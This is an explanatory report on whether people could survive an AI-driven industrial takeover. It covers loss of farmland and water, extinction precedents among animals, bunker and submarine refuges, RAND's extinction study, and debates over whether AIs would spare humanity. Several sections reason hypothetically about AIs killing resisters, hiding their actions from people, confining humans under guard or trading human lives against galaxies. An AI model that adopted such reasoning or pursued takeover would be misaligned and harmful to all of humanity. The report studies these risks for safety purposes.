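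Ireland kept exporting grain during the famine of the 1840s because the hungry had no money to buy it. About a million people died. Well over half of humanity now lives in towns and cities and buys nearly all its food, and the world's grain stocks would last only three or four months.

People who own land would survive high prices because they could live on the rent, at least while somebody enforces their property rights. People who grow, herd or catch their own food would also survive. A family that neither buys nor sells grain is unaffected by a price of $10 a kilogram, as long as nobody else wants its land.

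### Water and poison

Farms take about 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells. A machine economy could compete for that water mainly to use it as a coolant. If evaporating fresh water carried away all the heat from today's energy use, it would take about 260 cubic kilometres of water a year. People now withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, and the world's rivers carry about 40,000 to the sea. An economy that used fifteen times as much energy as today's could therefore evaporate about as much fresh water as people now withdraw, and one that used 150 times as much could evaporate about as much as the rivers carry.

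These are upper limits, because solar panels need little cooling and coastal plants can use seawater. The danger would be greatest for people downstream in dry countries. Egypt gets nearly all its water from the Nile, and a few large diversions upstream could leave more than 100 million people without a harvest. But people living above the diversions would keep their water, so wet hill country could remain habitable even if an AI economy emptied every large river. Where half a metre of rain falls a year, a 50-square-metre roof collects about 68 litres a day, enough drinking water for more than twenty people.

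*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. The world's population still grew by more than 80 million that year. Rain washes most such particles out of the air within a week or two, so the harm is worst in the region around the source.

Some toxic industrial chemicals travel far from where they are released. They evaporate in warm places, condense in cold ones and build up in animal fat. In the 1980s, researchers found several times more PCBs, one group of these chemicals, in the breast milk of Inuit women in northern Quebec than in the milk of women farther south. The Inuit had almost no industry of their own, but they ate seal and whale. A much larger output of such chemicals could damage the health and fertility of the same people who had survived the famine. This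 would be a slower danger than losing farmland, and its severity would depend on which chemicals the machines used.

### Could ecological collapse finish the job?

Losing land, water and clean air together might be worse than the sum of the separate losses. Kemp, an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says nobody knows whether a general ecological collapse could cause human extinction. He thinks no single hazard is likely to cause extinction directly. If humans did die out, he expects ecological collapse would be one of several causes.

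He illustrates this with a story set in 2075. The world has warmed by 4 °C, partly because AI uses so much energy, and NATO sprays particles into the upper air to reflect sunlight. The spraying worsens tensions between countries, and a nuclear war follows. The war stops the spraying, so the suppressed warming arrives within decades. The few billion survivors also face depleted seas, new diseases and an escaped strain of smallpox, and cannot rebuild the industry they need. The last person dies near Dunedin, New Zealand. No step alone would have killed everyone, but each adds to the harm from the one before.

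The land calculation is open to an objection that Kemp makes against the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimates the direct effects of climate change and concludes that they wouldn't make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Kemp rightly replies that this doesn't settle whether people would die out. People may not reach the land that stays habitable, or may not be able to live together there. Kemp's example is the Mayan city of Caracol, which came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was already suffering from war and inequality.

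Kemp also finds Mark Lynas's account, the most pessimistic of the popular ones, the most convincing. Lynas concludes that warming of 5 to 6 °C or more could lead to extinction. But Kemp is discussing a world in which people still control industry, and he thinks a more equal and cooperative society might survive the same conditions. Under a machine economy, people could still cooperate, but they could no longer shut industry down. Kemp's chapter therefore leaves extinction possible but doesn't show that losing land, water and clean air would be enough to cause it.

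### What happened to the animals?

Arguments about AI often compare humans with the animals that humans displaced. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to get a base rate from this history, starting from an estimate that half of all megafauna species died out soon after people arrived. (One common definition of megafauna is animals of at least 45 kilograms, which would include most adult humans.) But he points out that other clever animals have caused no such losses. If each of the eight great ape species counts as one trial, the average loss falls to about 6%, and if every primate species counts, it falls to about 0.1%. This range is too wide to tell us much about the odds, and what happened to the surviving animals is more informative.

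| Animals | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more | 57 | 11 | 19% |
| Horses and mules on US farms, 1920 to 1958 | Almost 26 million | Under 3.4 million | 13% |
| Chimpanzees, early 1900s to recent counts | About 1 million | 172,000 to 458,000 | 17 to 46% |
| Grauer's gorillas, before the war in eastern Congo to 2016 | 16,900 | 3,800 | 22% |

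The first row counts species and the others count animals. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) find that losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia and nearly total in Australia, where every land species of 50 kilograms or more disappeared. They blame humans and see little sign that climate mattered, though they say the question is still controversial. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) reach the same conclusion from country-by-country data on large mammals.

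*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used genetic data to study 139 surviving species and found that 91% of them had also declined. It estimated that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95% over 50,000 years.

The woolly mammoth is the clearest case of a small population surviving in a refuge long after the rest of its species died out. *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* describes a population of roughly 300 that lasted until about 3,700 years ago on an island off northern Siberia, beyond the reach of humans. By then the island had been cut off from the mainland for some 6,000 years, according to *Mitogenome evolution in the last surviving woolly mammoth population*. Whether a human group that small could last is a separate question.

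On other islands, distance protected large animals only until people arrived. Svenning and colleagues describe how extinctions on islands tended to come later than on the continents, about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and 600 years ago in New Zealand, and how many islands lost nearly all their large animals. People took tens of thousands of years to spread over the world, whereas an industry that doubles every year could do it within a couple of decades.

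Horses are a better comparison for people who have lost their jobs. American farmers replaced them because tractors were cheaper, not because they had anything against horses. In one southern study, tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) shows that the decline sped up, with numbers falling 44% in the twenty years to 1940 and 57% in the eight years to 1958. In the decade to 1958, about 40% of the animals leaving farms went to slaughter, mostly for dog and cat food.

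The number of American horses later recovered to around five million because people enjoy keeping them. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that horses whose work no longer covers their upkeep depend on human affection. In this report's terms, they live on a reservation, and their survival is weak evidence about whether people could survive among machines that felt nothing for them.

Great apes come closest to being victims of a side effect. Before the war, about 16,900 Grauer's gorillas lived in eastern Congo. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* estimates that 77% disappeared within one generation. The gorillas lived where miners came for ore, and armed groups in the mining camps ate them along with other wild animals.

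The chimpanzee figures are less certain. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives 172,000 to 300,000 survivors, while the subspecies counts in *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* total 380,000 to 458,000. Chimpanzees have vanished from four of the 25 countries where they used to live. Even so, every great ape species alive in 1900 still exists, after a century in which the human population roughly quadrupled.

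Humans differ from these animals in ways that mostly favour survival. There are eight billion of us, spread across every continent, and we can store food, plan a journey and warn each other. A machine economy would also have little use for human bodies, whereas hunters wanted mammoths for their meat. But living in many habitats protects us less than it might seem to, since many of the extinct species also tolerated a range of climates and foods.

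### Would people let it happen?

Unlike the animals, people could also organise. Those who saw solar panels replacing the last fields in their district would try to stop it. Panels are easy to smash, and 16 million square kilometres of them would be hard to guard. If the machines responded with force, they would be killing people on purpose rather than as a side effect.

This is a good objection to stories in which everyone starves without resisting. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the killing of protesters accounts for few of the deaths, so the catastrophe remains unintentional. They count a catastrophe as intentional if someone meant to kill even part of the population and almost everyone died as a result. A campaign against saboteurs that spread until it had killed nearly everybody would therefore be intentional, not side-effect extinction.

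How far such a campaign went would depend on what the machines were trying to prevent. To protect a solar farm, they would only have to stop the people attacking it, and could leave people in distant mountains alone. Killing those people too would make sense only if they might become dangerous later. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that they might, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could rival the first.

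In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano replies that this matters mainly while AIs are weak. Weak AIs might kill many people because they have no other way to be sure of winning, but powerful ones could guard against humanity with very little effort. The threat also depends on who is left. A few thousand herders in Greenland could not build a rival AI, as a city with engineers and a chip factory conceivably might, and hunting them down would take more effort than ignoring them.

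## Could people outlast the change in shelters of their own?

Once industry took the last valleys or the heat outdoors became lethal, people without help from AIs could survive only in habitats they built and ran themselves. Governments and companies have already dug hundreds of thousands of bunkers, and a few researchers have asked whether these or better ones could save the species. They mostly use "refuge" to mean any place where people might outlive a disaster, including sealed bunkers and submarines.

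### The shelters people have built or designed

Few shelters hold more than about a year's food. Beckstead (2015) surveyed existing shelters in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and four and a half months of food. Radius Engineering, a private supplier, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010 and claims they can protect their occupants for six months to five years. Another company, Vivos, planned places for 6,000 people, with a year's food and a vault of frozen sperm and eggs.

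Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would often decide whether humanity recovers. A refuge does so only if the people inside survive and can then help in a way that nobody outside could. In most disasters, plenty of people survive outside, including farmers, hunters and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. In some, even the people inside die, and he counts runaway AI among these because a powerful hostile force could easily kill any survivors. That reasoning depends on hostility, so it doesn't apply to an indifferent economy. But Beckstead also thinks refuges are of little use against very long-term environmental damage, which a machine economy would cause.

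Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, are more hopeful, at least about shorter disasters. They propose converting the US Navy's Ohio-class submarines, which carry 155 people and 24 nuclear missiles. Replacing the missiles with the same weight of supplies, 1,416 tonnes, would give the crew 5 kilograms per person per day for five years. Corrosion and barnacles would force the submarine into a dock after about five years anyway. But the longest known dive lasted only about three months, and elsewhere in the paper Turchin and Green say a rebuilt submarine could stay independent of the surface for just six months.

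Their more ambitious designs exist only on paper:

| Design | People | Time without the surface | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine, built as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| A giant "ark" submarine | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20–100 billion |
| Ten submarines, each with its own port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

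The ark would be perhaps twenty times larger than any submarine built so far. The fleet with port islands depends on having somewhere safe to land.

An island offers more room than a submarine, but protects people only while its air and soil stay healthy. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green look for remote, fertile islands with a harbour and 100 to 1,000 inhabitants. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It lies 3,000 kilometres from Réunion and has about 45 residents, 3,000 sheep and no airport. It has no large trees for building new ships, so people who lost theirs might never be able to leave.

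Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson look at whole countries instead. Their 2020 paper, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people each on nine kinds of resilience. In a related index, from *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Australia scores 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Boyd and Wilson have also studied which islands could feed themselves through a nuclear winter. Closing a country's borders can keep out a virus, but it won't stop an industry from taking the country's land.

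### Growing food without the Sun

People in a shelter can't live on stored food for centuries. Even at 600 grams of dry rice per person a day, the smallest ration that Turchin and Green mention, 10,000 people would eat about 2,200 tonnes a year, or 660,000 tonnes in three centuries. Most of it would spoil long before anyone ate it. The inhabitants would have to grow their food and recycle their air and water.

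The best-known attempt to live in a sealed habitat is Biosphere 2, a glasshouse covering 1.27 hectares in Arizona. Eight people lived in it from September 1991 to September 1993. They grew about four-fifths of their food and lost a lot of weight. In the first sixteen months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%, equivalent to an altitude of around 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump in more from outside.

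Researchers eventually traced the cause to microbes in the rich soil, which were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned this carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's bare concrete absorbed much of it first. The pollinating insects and most of the small vertebrate species died out, while ants and cockroaches thrived. All this happened even though the building had sunlight and a gas-fired power plant outside to run its pumps, fans and cooling.

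A shelter with a reliable power supply could avoid the oxygen problem. Nuclear submarines make oxygen by splitting water with electricity, which takes only about 0.2 kilowatts per person. Submarines usually remove carbon dioxide with chemicals that run out, but in a shelter that grew all its own food, the crops would absorb roughly as much carbon dioxide as the people breathed out. Recycling or desalinating water also takes little power.

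Food takes far more. A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 120 watts. Good LED lamps turn around two-thirds of their electricity into light that plants can use, and a well-run crop might store 3% of that light as food. The lamps for one person therefore need

120 W ÷ (0.67 × 0.03) ≈ 6,000 W

The best laboratory wheat stores 4 or 5% of the light, which would bring this down to about 4 kilowatts. Pumps, fans, workshops and homes might add another kilowatt. At 5 to 7 kilowatts per person, 10,000 people would need 50 to 70 megawatts around the clock, about as much electricity as 50,000 American homes use.

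They could save much of this power by giving up crops. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) suggests making food chemically instead. Growing bacteria on hydrogen, for example, turns electricity into food several times as efficiently as growing wheat under lamps. The whole shelter might then run on about 2 kilowatts per person, but its inhabitants would depend on a small chemical industry for all their food.

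### Sixty megawatts for three centuries

Few energy sources can supply 60 megawatts underground for that long. Diesel generators would burn about 110,000 tonnes of fuel a year and consume more than three times that weight of oxygen. Engineers have built large hydroelectric stations inside mountains, but these need rain and a river that nobody upstream has diverted. Solar panels would need the same land as the machine economy.

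Nuclear fission is much more compact. A reactor of this size would use about one and a half tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so a supply for three centuries would weigh around 440 tonnes and fit in a single hall. If each reactor lasted sixty years, the inhabitants would need five in succession, and they would have to store the later ones from the start unless they could build them in the shelter.

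Geothermal power has the longest record. Engineers at Larderello in Italy have made electricity from underground steam for more than a century, and one large Icelandic plant, Hellisheiði, produces about 300 megawatts. But wells lose pressure, so operators keep drilling new ones. A shelter would need a drilling rig, steel pipe and a favourable site.

Getting rid of heat is nearly as difficult as producing power. A reactor that makes 60 megawatts of electricity also gives off about 120 megawatts of waste heat, and the electricity itself becomes heat after use. To carry away the full 180 megawatts, the shelter would have to warm more than four tonnes of water by 10 °C every second. Without running water, it could spread the heat through the surrounding rock, but even a cubic kilometre of rock would warm by about 2.6 °C a year.

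Baum and his co-authors suggest laying pipes through the rock, or building near running groundwater or in ice. A cubic kilometre of ice would absorb the heat for about 54 years before it had all melted. Turchin and Green prefer submarines partly because the sea is a ready-made coolant. They think bunkers deeper than a kilometre would be extremely difficult to run, since rock warms by about 25 °C per kilometre and could be at 40 °C or more by then. (Gold miners in South Africa work at almost four kilometres, but only because machinery on the surface sends down ice.)

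A shelter therefore can't be completely sealed off. It has to keep releasing heat into a river, an ice sheet or the sea. If the surface became lethally hot, the shelter would also lose the cool surroundings its cooling system depends on.

### The parts run out before the fuel

An LED lamp lasts about 50,000 hours, or eight and a half years at 16 hours a day. Lighting crops for 10,000 people would take around 125,000 lamps of 600 watts each. Over three centuries, the inhabitants would use 35 sets, or more than four million lamps. They couldn't replace the lamps without semiconductor factories.

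The same problem affects pumps, bearings, filters, valves and control electronics. Turchin and Green suggest carrying a large stock of spares and metal 3D printers, but the printers would also need spares and metal powder. The inhabitants could use simpler equipment that they knew how to repair. Sodium lamps, for example, are easier to make than LEDs but would need nearly twice as much power.

In their paper on islands, Turchin and Green guess that New Zealand, which then had 4.7 million people, could maintain at least a mid-twentieth-century level of technology by itself, though not an advanced computer industry. A shelter for 10,000 would have about one five-hundredth of that workforce, yet its people would need reactors, lamps and chemical plants to survive from day to day. That dependence seems to me a poor basis for self-sufficiency, because a self-sufficient society can normally fall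 back on simpler farming when its machines fail, and people in a sealed shelter could not.

A careful group with a very large store of spare parts might last several decades, perhaps a century or two, but nobody has demonstrated even five years without outside supplies.

### How many people would it take?

Estimates of the minimum viable population run from one person to many thousands, mostly because they assume different things about what happens next.

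| Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One fertile woman | A store of sperm or embryos that works until the population is large |
| About 70 | Founders with plenty of empty land, as in Polynesia and the Americas |
| 100 | Survivors who live close together in a healthy environment |
| 50 in the short term, 500 in the long term | Breeding adults only |
| A few thousand | Enough people to revive the species eventually |
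| Many thousands | Survivors scattered over the Earth who can't reach each other |

The figures of one, 100 and many thousands come from Hanson (2007), *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, chose 100 as a reference point because genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 people settled both Polynesia and the New World. He counts the people still alive after society has collapsed. In his example, only one in fifty of those who survive the disaster also survives the collapse, so 5,000 people would have to survive the disaster for 100 to remain after the collapse.

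Turchin and Green apply the 50/500 rule of thumb from ecology to submarine crews. Fifty breeding adults are supposed to be enough to avoid the worst of inbreeding, and 500 enough to keep the genetic variety a population needs to adapt. Some geneticists would double both numbers.

The arithmetic behind the rule is simple. If a population stays at *N* breeding adults for *t* generations, the share of its genetic variety that remains is roughly

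(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

Over five centuries, or about 20 generations, a population with 500 breeding adults would lose 2% of its genetic variety, one with 100 would lose 10%, and one with 50 would lose 18%. For comparison, the children of first cousins have about 6% less than average, and the children of a brother and sister 25% less. The founders of Polynesia escaped most of this loss because their numbers grew quickly. The population of a shelter with a fixed number of beds can't keep growing, and of 155 inhabitants perhaps only 50 would be the right age to have children.

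Inbreeding at that level would be harmful but probably not fatal to the group. Turchin and Green cite evidence that marriages between first cousins raise the rate of birth defects from about 3% to 4–5%. Frozen sperm and embryos take up little space and would help more than extra beds, if the freezers kept working. A shelter for 10,000 would have enough people by almost any of these estimates, so genetics would limit its survival less than the supply of spare parts would.

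Confinement might be a stronger limit on how long people could stay in a shelter. The eight people in Biosphere 2 split into two factions that barely spoke to each other. Submarine crews cope better, but they go home after about three months.

### RAND's attempt to kill everyone on paper

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of AI and human extinction in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI could use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everybody,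 without asking whether it would want to.

The study found nuclear weapons to be the weakest of the three. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The study also concluded that AI couldn't cause a nuclear attack at present because of the safeguards on launching one. It warned that this could change if armed forces built AI into their decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

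Pathogens are a plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, far above the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to killing everyone is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them another way.

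The team also found climate change a plausible threat once it looked beyond carbon dioxide. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave people able to live near the poles, but Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. That amount looks too small. Three hundred million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest, would trap about 7 watts per square metre, nearly as much as two doublings of carbon dioxide. This would probably warm the planet by 5 or 6 °C, and people could still live in cold regions. The team may have assumed much stronger feedbacks.

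Vermeer argues that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, could win people's help and hide its actions from them, and could keep running without them.

RAND's test is for a campaign of extermination, and the climate scenario doesn't really depend on one. A production web would have the factories and could carry on without people, but it wouldn't aim to exterminate them, so by RAND's test it should be harmless to the species. However, gases trap the same amount of heat whether a factory releases them to kill people or because nobody sealed the equipment. RAND's work does support the narrower claim that a single blow is unlikely to reach every isolated group.

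### No date for coming out

Time matters much less to an expanding economy than to an attacker who has to strike before people can respond. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly argues that a hostile AI could take billions of years to carry out its plans once humans had permanently lost control.

Nearly all research on refuges assumes that the danger will pass. Hanson imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with a way to monitor the surface. He would house real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in them, because a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society. They would come out when conditions allowed, hunt until there were enough of them to farm, and restore today's population within about 20,000 years. Turchin and Green likewise say refuges won't help if the biosphere fails to recover within 10 to 50 years.

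Hanson's mathematics shows how badly a growing threat fits this plan. He wants a formula for a disaster in which some people are much harder to kill than others. If *T* is the total population, *S* the severity of the disaster and *D* the number of deaths, he suggests

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

The number of survivors is then *T*²/(*S* + *T*). A disaster whose severity equals the population kills half of the people, which today would leave four billion. Beyond that, each doubling of severity roughly halves the number of survivors, and it takes about 26 doublings to reduce them to 100 people.

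An earthquake or a war has a fixed severity *S*, and anyone still alive afterwards can start rebuilding. If severity instead rose in step with an economy that doubles every year, the number of survivors would fall from four billion to 100 in 26 years and keep falling. A shelter that could withstand twice as much would give its inhabitants one more year. Hanson chose the formula for illustration, and the damage from industry needn't grow in proportion to its size, but a fixed amount of protection will eventually fail if the damage keeps growing.

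The economy could stop growing, or its growth could move into space. If it then shut down its industry on Earth, the waste heat would escape fairly quickly and people might be able to leave their shelters. They would have to wait far longer if the air was full of gases that last a thousand years.

The economy might also happen to leave a shelter undisturbed. Solar panels on the surface wouldn't interfere with a bunker 500 metres below, as long as their builders left its air shafts and cooling water alone. A shelter in granite with no useful ore would be safer from miners than one in an old copper mine. But the inhabitants would need power and a way to get rid of heat, and the rivers, geothermal fields and cold coasts that could meet those needs are valuable to industry for the same reasons. The waste heat would also make the shelter hard to hide.

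Turchin and Green point out that a hostile AI that ignored small remote groups at first might not keep ignoring them. Similarly, an indifferent economy could leave a shelter undisturbed for decades and then drill through it to reach geothermal heat.

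## Would it cost AIs much to leave people a place to live?

An economy that drills through an occupied shelter could have drilled a few kilometres away with almost no extra resources. Several writers on AI takeover think powerful AIs could also leave humanity as a whole somewhere to live, using so few resources that a very weak motive would be enough. They disagree mostly about whether AIs would have even a weak motive.

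### Why complete indifference would be fatal

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would kill everyone if it were truly indifferent to people and powerful enough to use any resource. He says it would harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun, as long as living things yielded more energy than it took to collect them. The extra energy would let it launch spacecraft slightly sooner and so reach more galaxies.

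Soares adds that the AI's use of the Sun would kill people anyway, and that people left alone might build a rival AI. He doesn't expect trade to save anyone, because the AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

The conclusion follows almost directly from assuming indifference, because an AI that gains nothing by sparing people has no reason to give up even a small amount of resources to do so. The argument also assumes that the AI has a use for everything. An economy that stopped expanding once it had taken the good farmland could be just as indifferent and still leave people alive in the hills. Soares later added a line stressing that he was only explaining what a truly indifferent AI would do.

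Paul Christiano replies that AIs might kill everyone out of total indifference, but he thinks wars between AIs, killings by weak AIs during a takeover, and preferences that conflict with human survival are all more likely reasons. He guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on almost anything, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well.

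### The price of a month

Christiano thinks the main drawback for AIs of sparing people is delay. Keeping the Earth livable means expanding more carefully, which he guesses would slow an AI civilisation by more like a month than a year. He adds that on MIRI's view of how fast AI will develop, which he finds implausible, the delay would be only hours or days.

Cosmology puts a price on delay. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are steadily moving beyond the reach of anything that leaves the Earth, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we can still affect is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is three times as large as the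 fall in radius:

3 × 1/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1/(5.5 billion)

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A month's delay would lose a twelfth as much, about one part in 60 billion. That is within Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but a delay would put about the same share of them out of reach. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which Ord says is the standard view but not settled. Without that acceleration, galaxies wouldn't slip out of reach in this way, and a delay would probably lose even fewer of them.

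*Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) argues that a civilisation determined to use as much energy as possible would try to secure stars before they became unreachable. But it would have very little reason to rush. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the civilisation's spacecraft just one part in 5 billion faster. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise says that the relative loss is what matters. An AI that spent an extra month protecting people would lose as much as one that spent the month testing its engines.

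The delay may be longer than a month. If keeping the Earth livable left industry half the size it would otherwise have reached before moving into space, it would need one more doubling to catch up. That would take about a year by Binder's main estimate of industrial growth, or ten days to a month at his upper limit. If industry had to stay a thousand times smaller, it would need ten doublings. At one doubling a year, the AIs would lose two parts in a billion to the ten-year delay, which is above Christiano's range but still a tiny share.

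All these shares are small because the universe is so large. For an economy that never left the Earth, the share that matters would be the share of the Earth's land. Feeding eight billion people by intensive farming would take roughly 8 to 16 million square kilometres, or 5 to 11% of that land, which would be a significant loss to an economy short of space. Feeding 10,000 people would take about a ten-millionth of the land. So AIs would lose little by sparing a remnant in either case, but sparing billions of people would be a small loss only for AIs that expected to expand into space.

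### From a living planet to a stored copy

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research compare how much AIs would give up to spare people in different ways. The AIs could preserve the Earth, or they could destroy the biosphere and keep people in an enclosed reservation. They would give up the least by scanning people's brains and keeping only the uploads. The table combines Greenblatt's estimates with Ord's rate of loss. For uploads, he gives the share, and the delay is calculated from it.

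| What the AIs keep | Delay to their expansion | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, still livable | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Probably under 1 in 5 billion |
| People, in an enclosed reservation | Probably under 1 month | Probably under 1 in 60 billion |
| Uploads only | About 2 days | About 1 in a trillion |

In the comments on his post, Greenblatt explains why a reservation would cause little delay. The AIs could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build the enclosures, then move people in. They would pause the expansion if its damage threatened to kill anyone before the move. Once their civilisation had spread to other galaxies, giving humanity an entire star would take less than one part in 10²⁰ of their resources. That is consistent with Ord's count of 10²¹ to 10²³ reachable stars.

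One commenter doubts that keeping generations of people alive would take only a thousand times as many resources as storing their scans. Greenblatt replies that both options use up resources mainly by delaying the AIs at the start, because the AIs have to round people up either way. By that reasoning, the resources needed for the two could be even closer than the table suggests.

The option that takes the fewest resources is also the worst for the people concerned. Greenblatt agrees that a paused upload that nobody ever restarts is dead, though he expects AIs that made uploads would run them if they had any reason to. Only the options in the first two rows of the table would prevent biological extinction.

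### Sunlight and guards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, accepts that an AI would give up very little by sparing people but denies that this makes it likely to spare them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he considers an AI that builds a shell of solar collectors around the Sun and would have to leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth covers only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

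The comparison shows that being able to spare something easily isn't by itself a reason to give it. But Arnault does spend money on things he cares about. In 2019, his family and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. The argument for survival requires only that an AI care enough about humanity to give up a far smaller share of its wealth than Arnault pledged for the cathedral.

Lost sunlight would also matter much less than delay. Over a century, giving up that fraction of its energy would lose the AI as much energy as switching everything off for 1.4 seconds. But the AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, which makes it a tempting source of material for building computers. If the AI took the Sun apart, the Earth would freeze and people could live only in a reservation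 with its own light and heat.

If Soares's point about rivals meant that people needed constant watching, sparing them would take more resources. He argues that taking humans apart would be easier than building a monitoring system that they could never evade. The researcher Carl Shulman replies in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. Running the guards would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. The guards would be the same machines that the AIs used everywhere else, and they could also look after the habitat.

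The arithmetic supports Shulman. Even if each person's food, housing and guards used 10,000 watts, eight billion people would use about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. The AIs could further reduce the threat from people by removing chip factories and computers. People then couldn't build a rival AI, though many would starve unless the AIs fed them.

### A small share or a small price?

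The case for human survival depends on what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. It might be willing to spend a fixed small share of its resources on them, however rich it became. Or it might place a fixed small value on them and weigh that against what else it could do with the resources.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post uses fruit to explain the difference. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a living humanity to an empty Earth might still choose one more galaxy over keeping humanity alive.

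A comment on Redwood Research's copy of the post describes an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. This AI would give up at most eight million stars to avoid killing all eight billion people. The commenter thinks it would slow its expansion to spare them. But delay puts three galaxies a year out of reach, and at 100 billion stars per galaxy, the AI would lose eight million stars in about 14 minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each human life at about three stars.

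Greenblatt replies that he means an AI's willingness to give up a share of its resources. He agrees that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour existing humans. But he doubts that all advanced minds would be like that. He says even people who mostly try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter thinks people set aside a share of their resources because they are bad at grasping very large numbers, and that a superintelligence wouldn't have this weakness.

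An AI could also lose much more by sparing people if it were impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8% of what it wanted, or roughly 500 million times as much as the lost galaxies. Greenblatt notes that AIs this impatient would have less reason to seize power and more reason to make deals with people. But many companies are impatient in this way, since they expect an investment to earn about 10% a year. If the firms in Critch's production web kept similar targets, they would give little weight to how many galaxies they could reach in a billion years.

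Some AIs might want people to survive but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny goals that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might do better, but counts this kind of neglect among the ways a weak motive could fail to protect people. Another is a race between AIs, where any delay could mean losing to a rival.

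### Could training leave a little kindness?

The simplest reason an AI might leave people a place to live is that some concern for them survives from training. Christiano says that preferences form in messy ways, and that he knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care about people at all. Greenblatt thinks that ordinary commercial training could easily produce a small preference for respecting the wishes of beings that already exist, even if nobody worked hard on alignment (making an AI's goals match the ones its builders intended).

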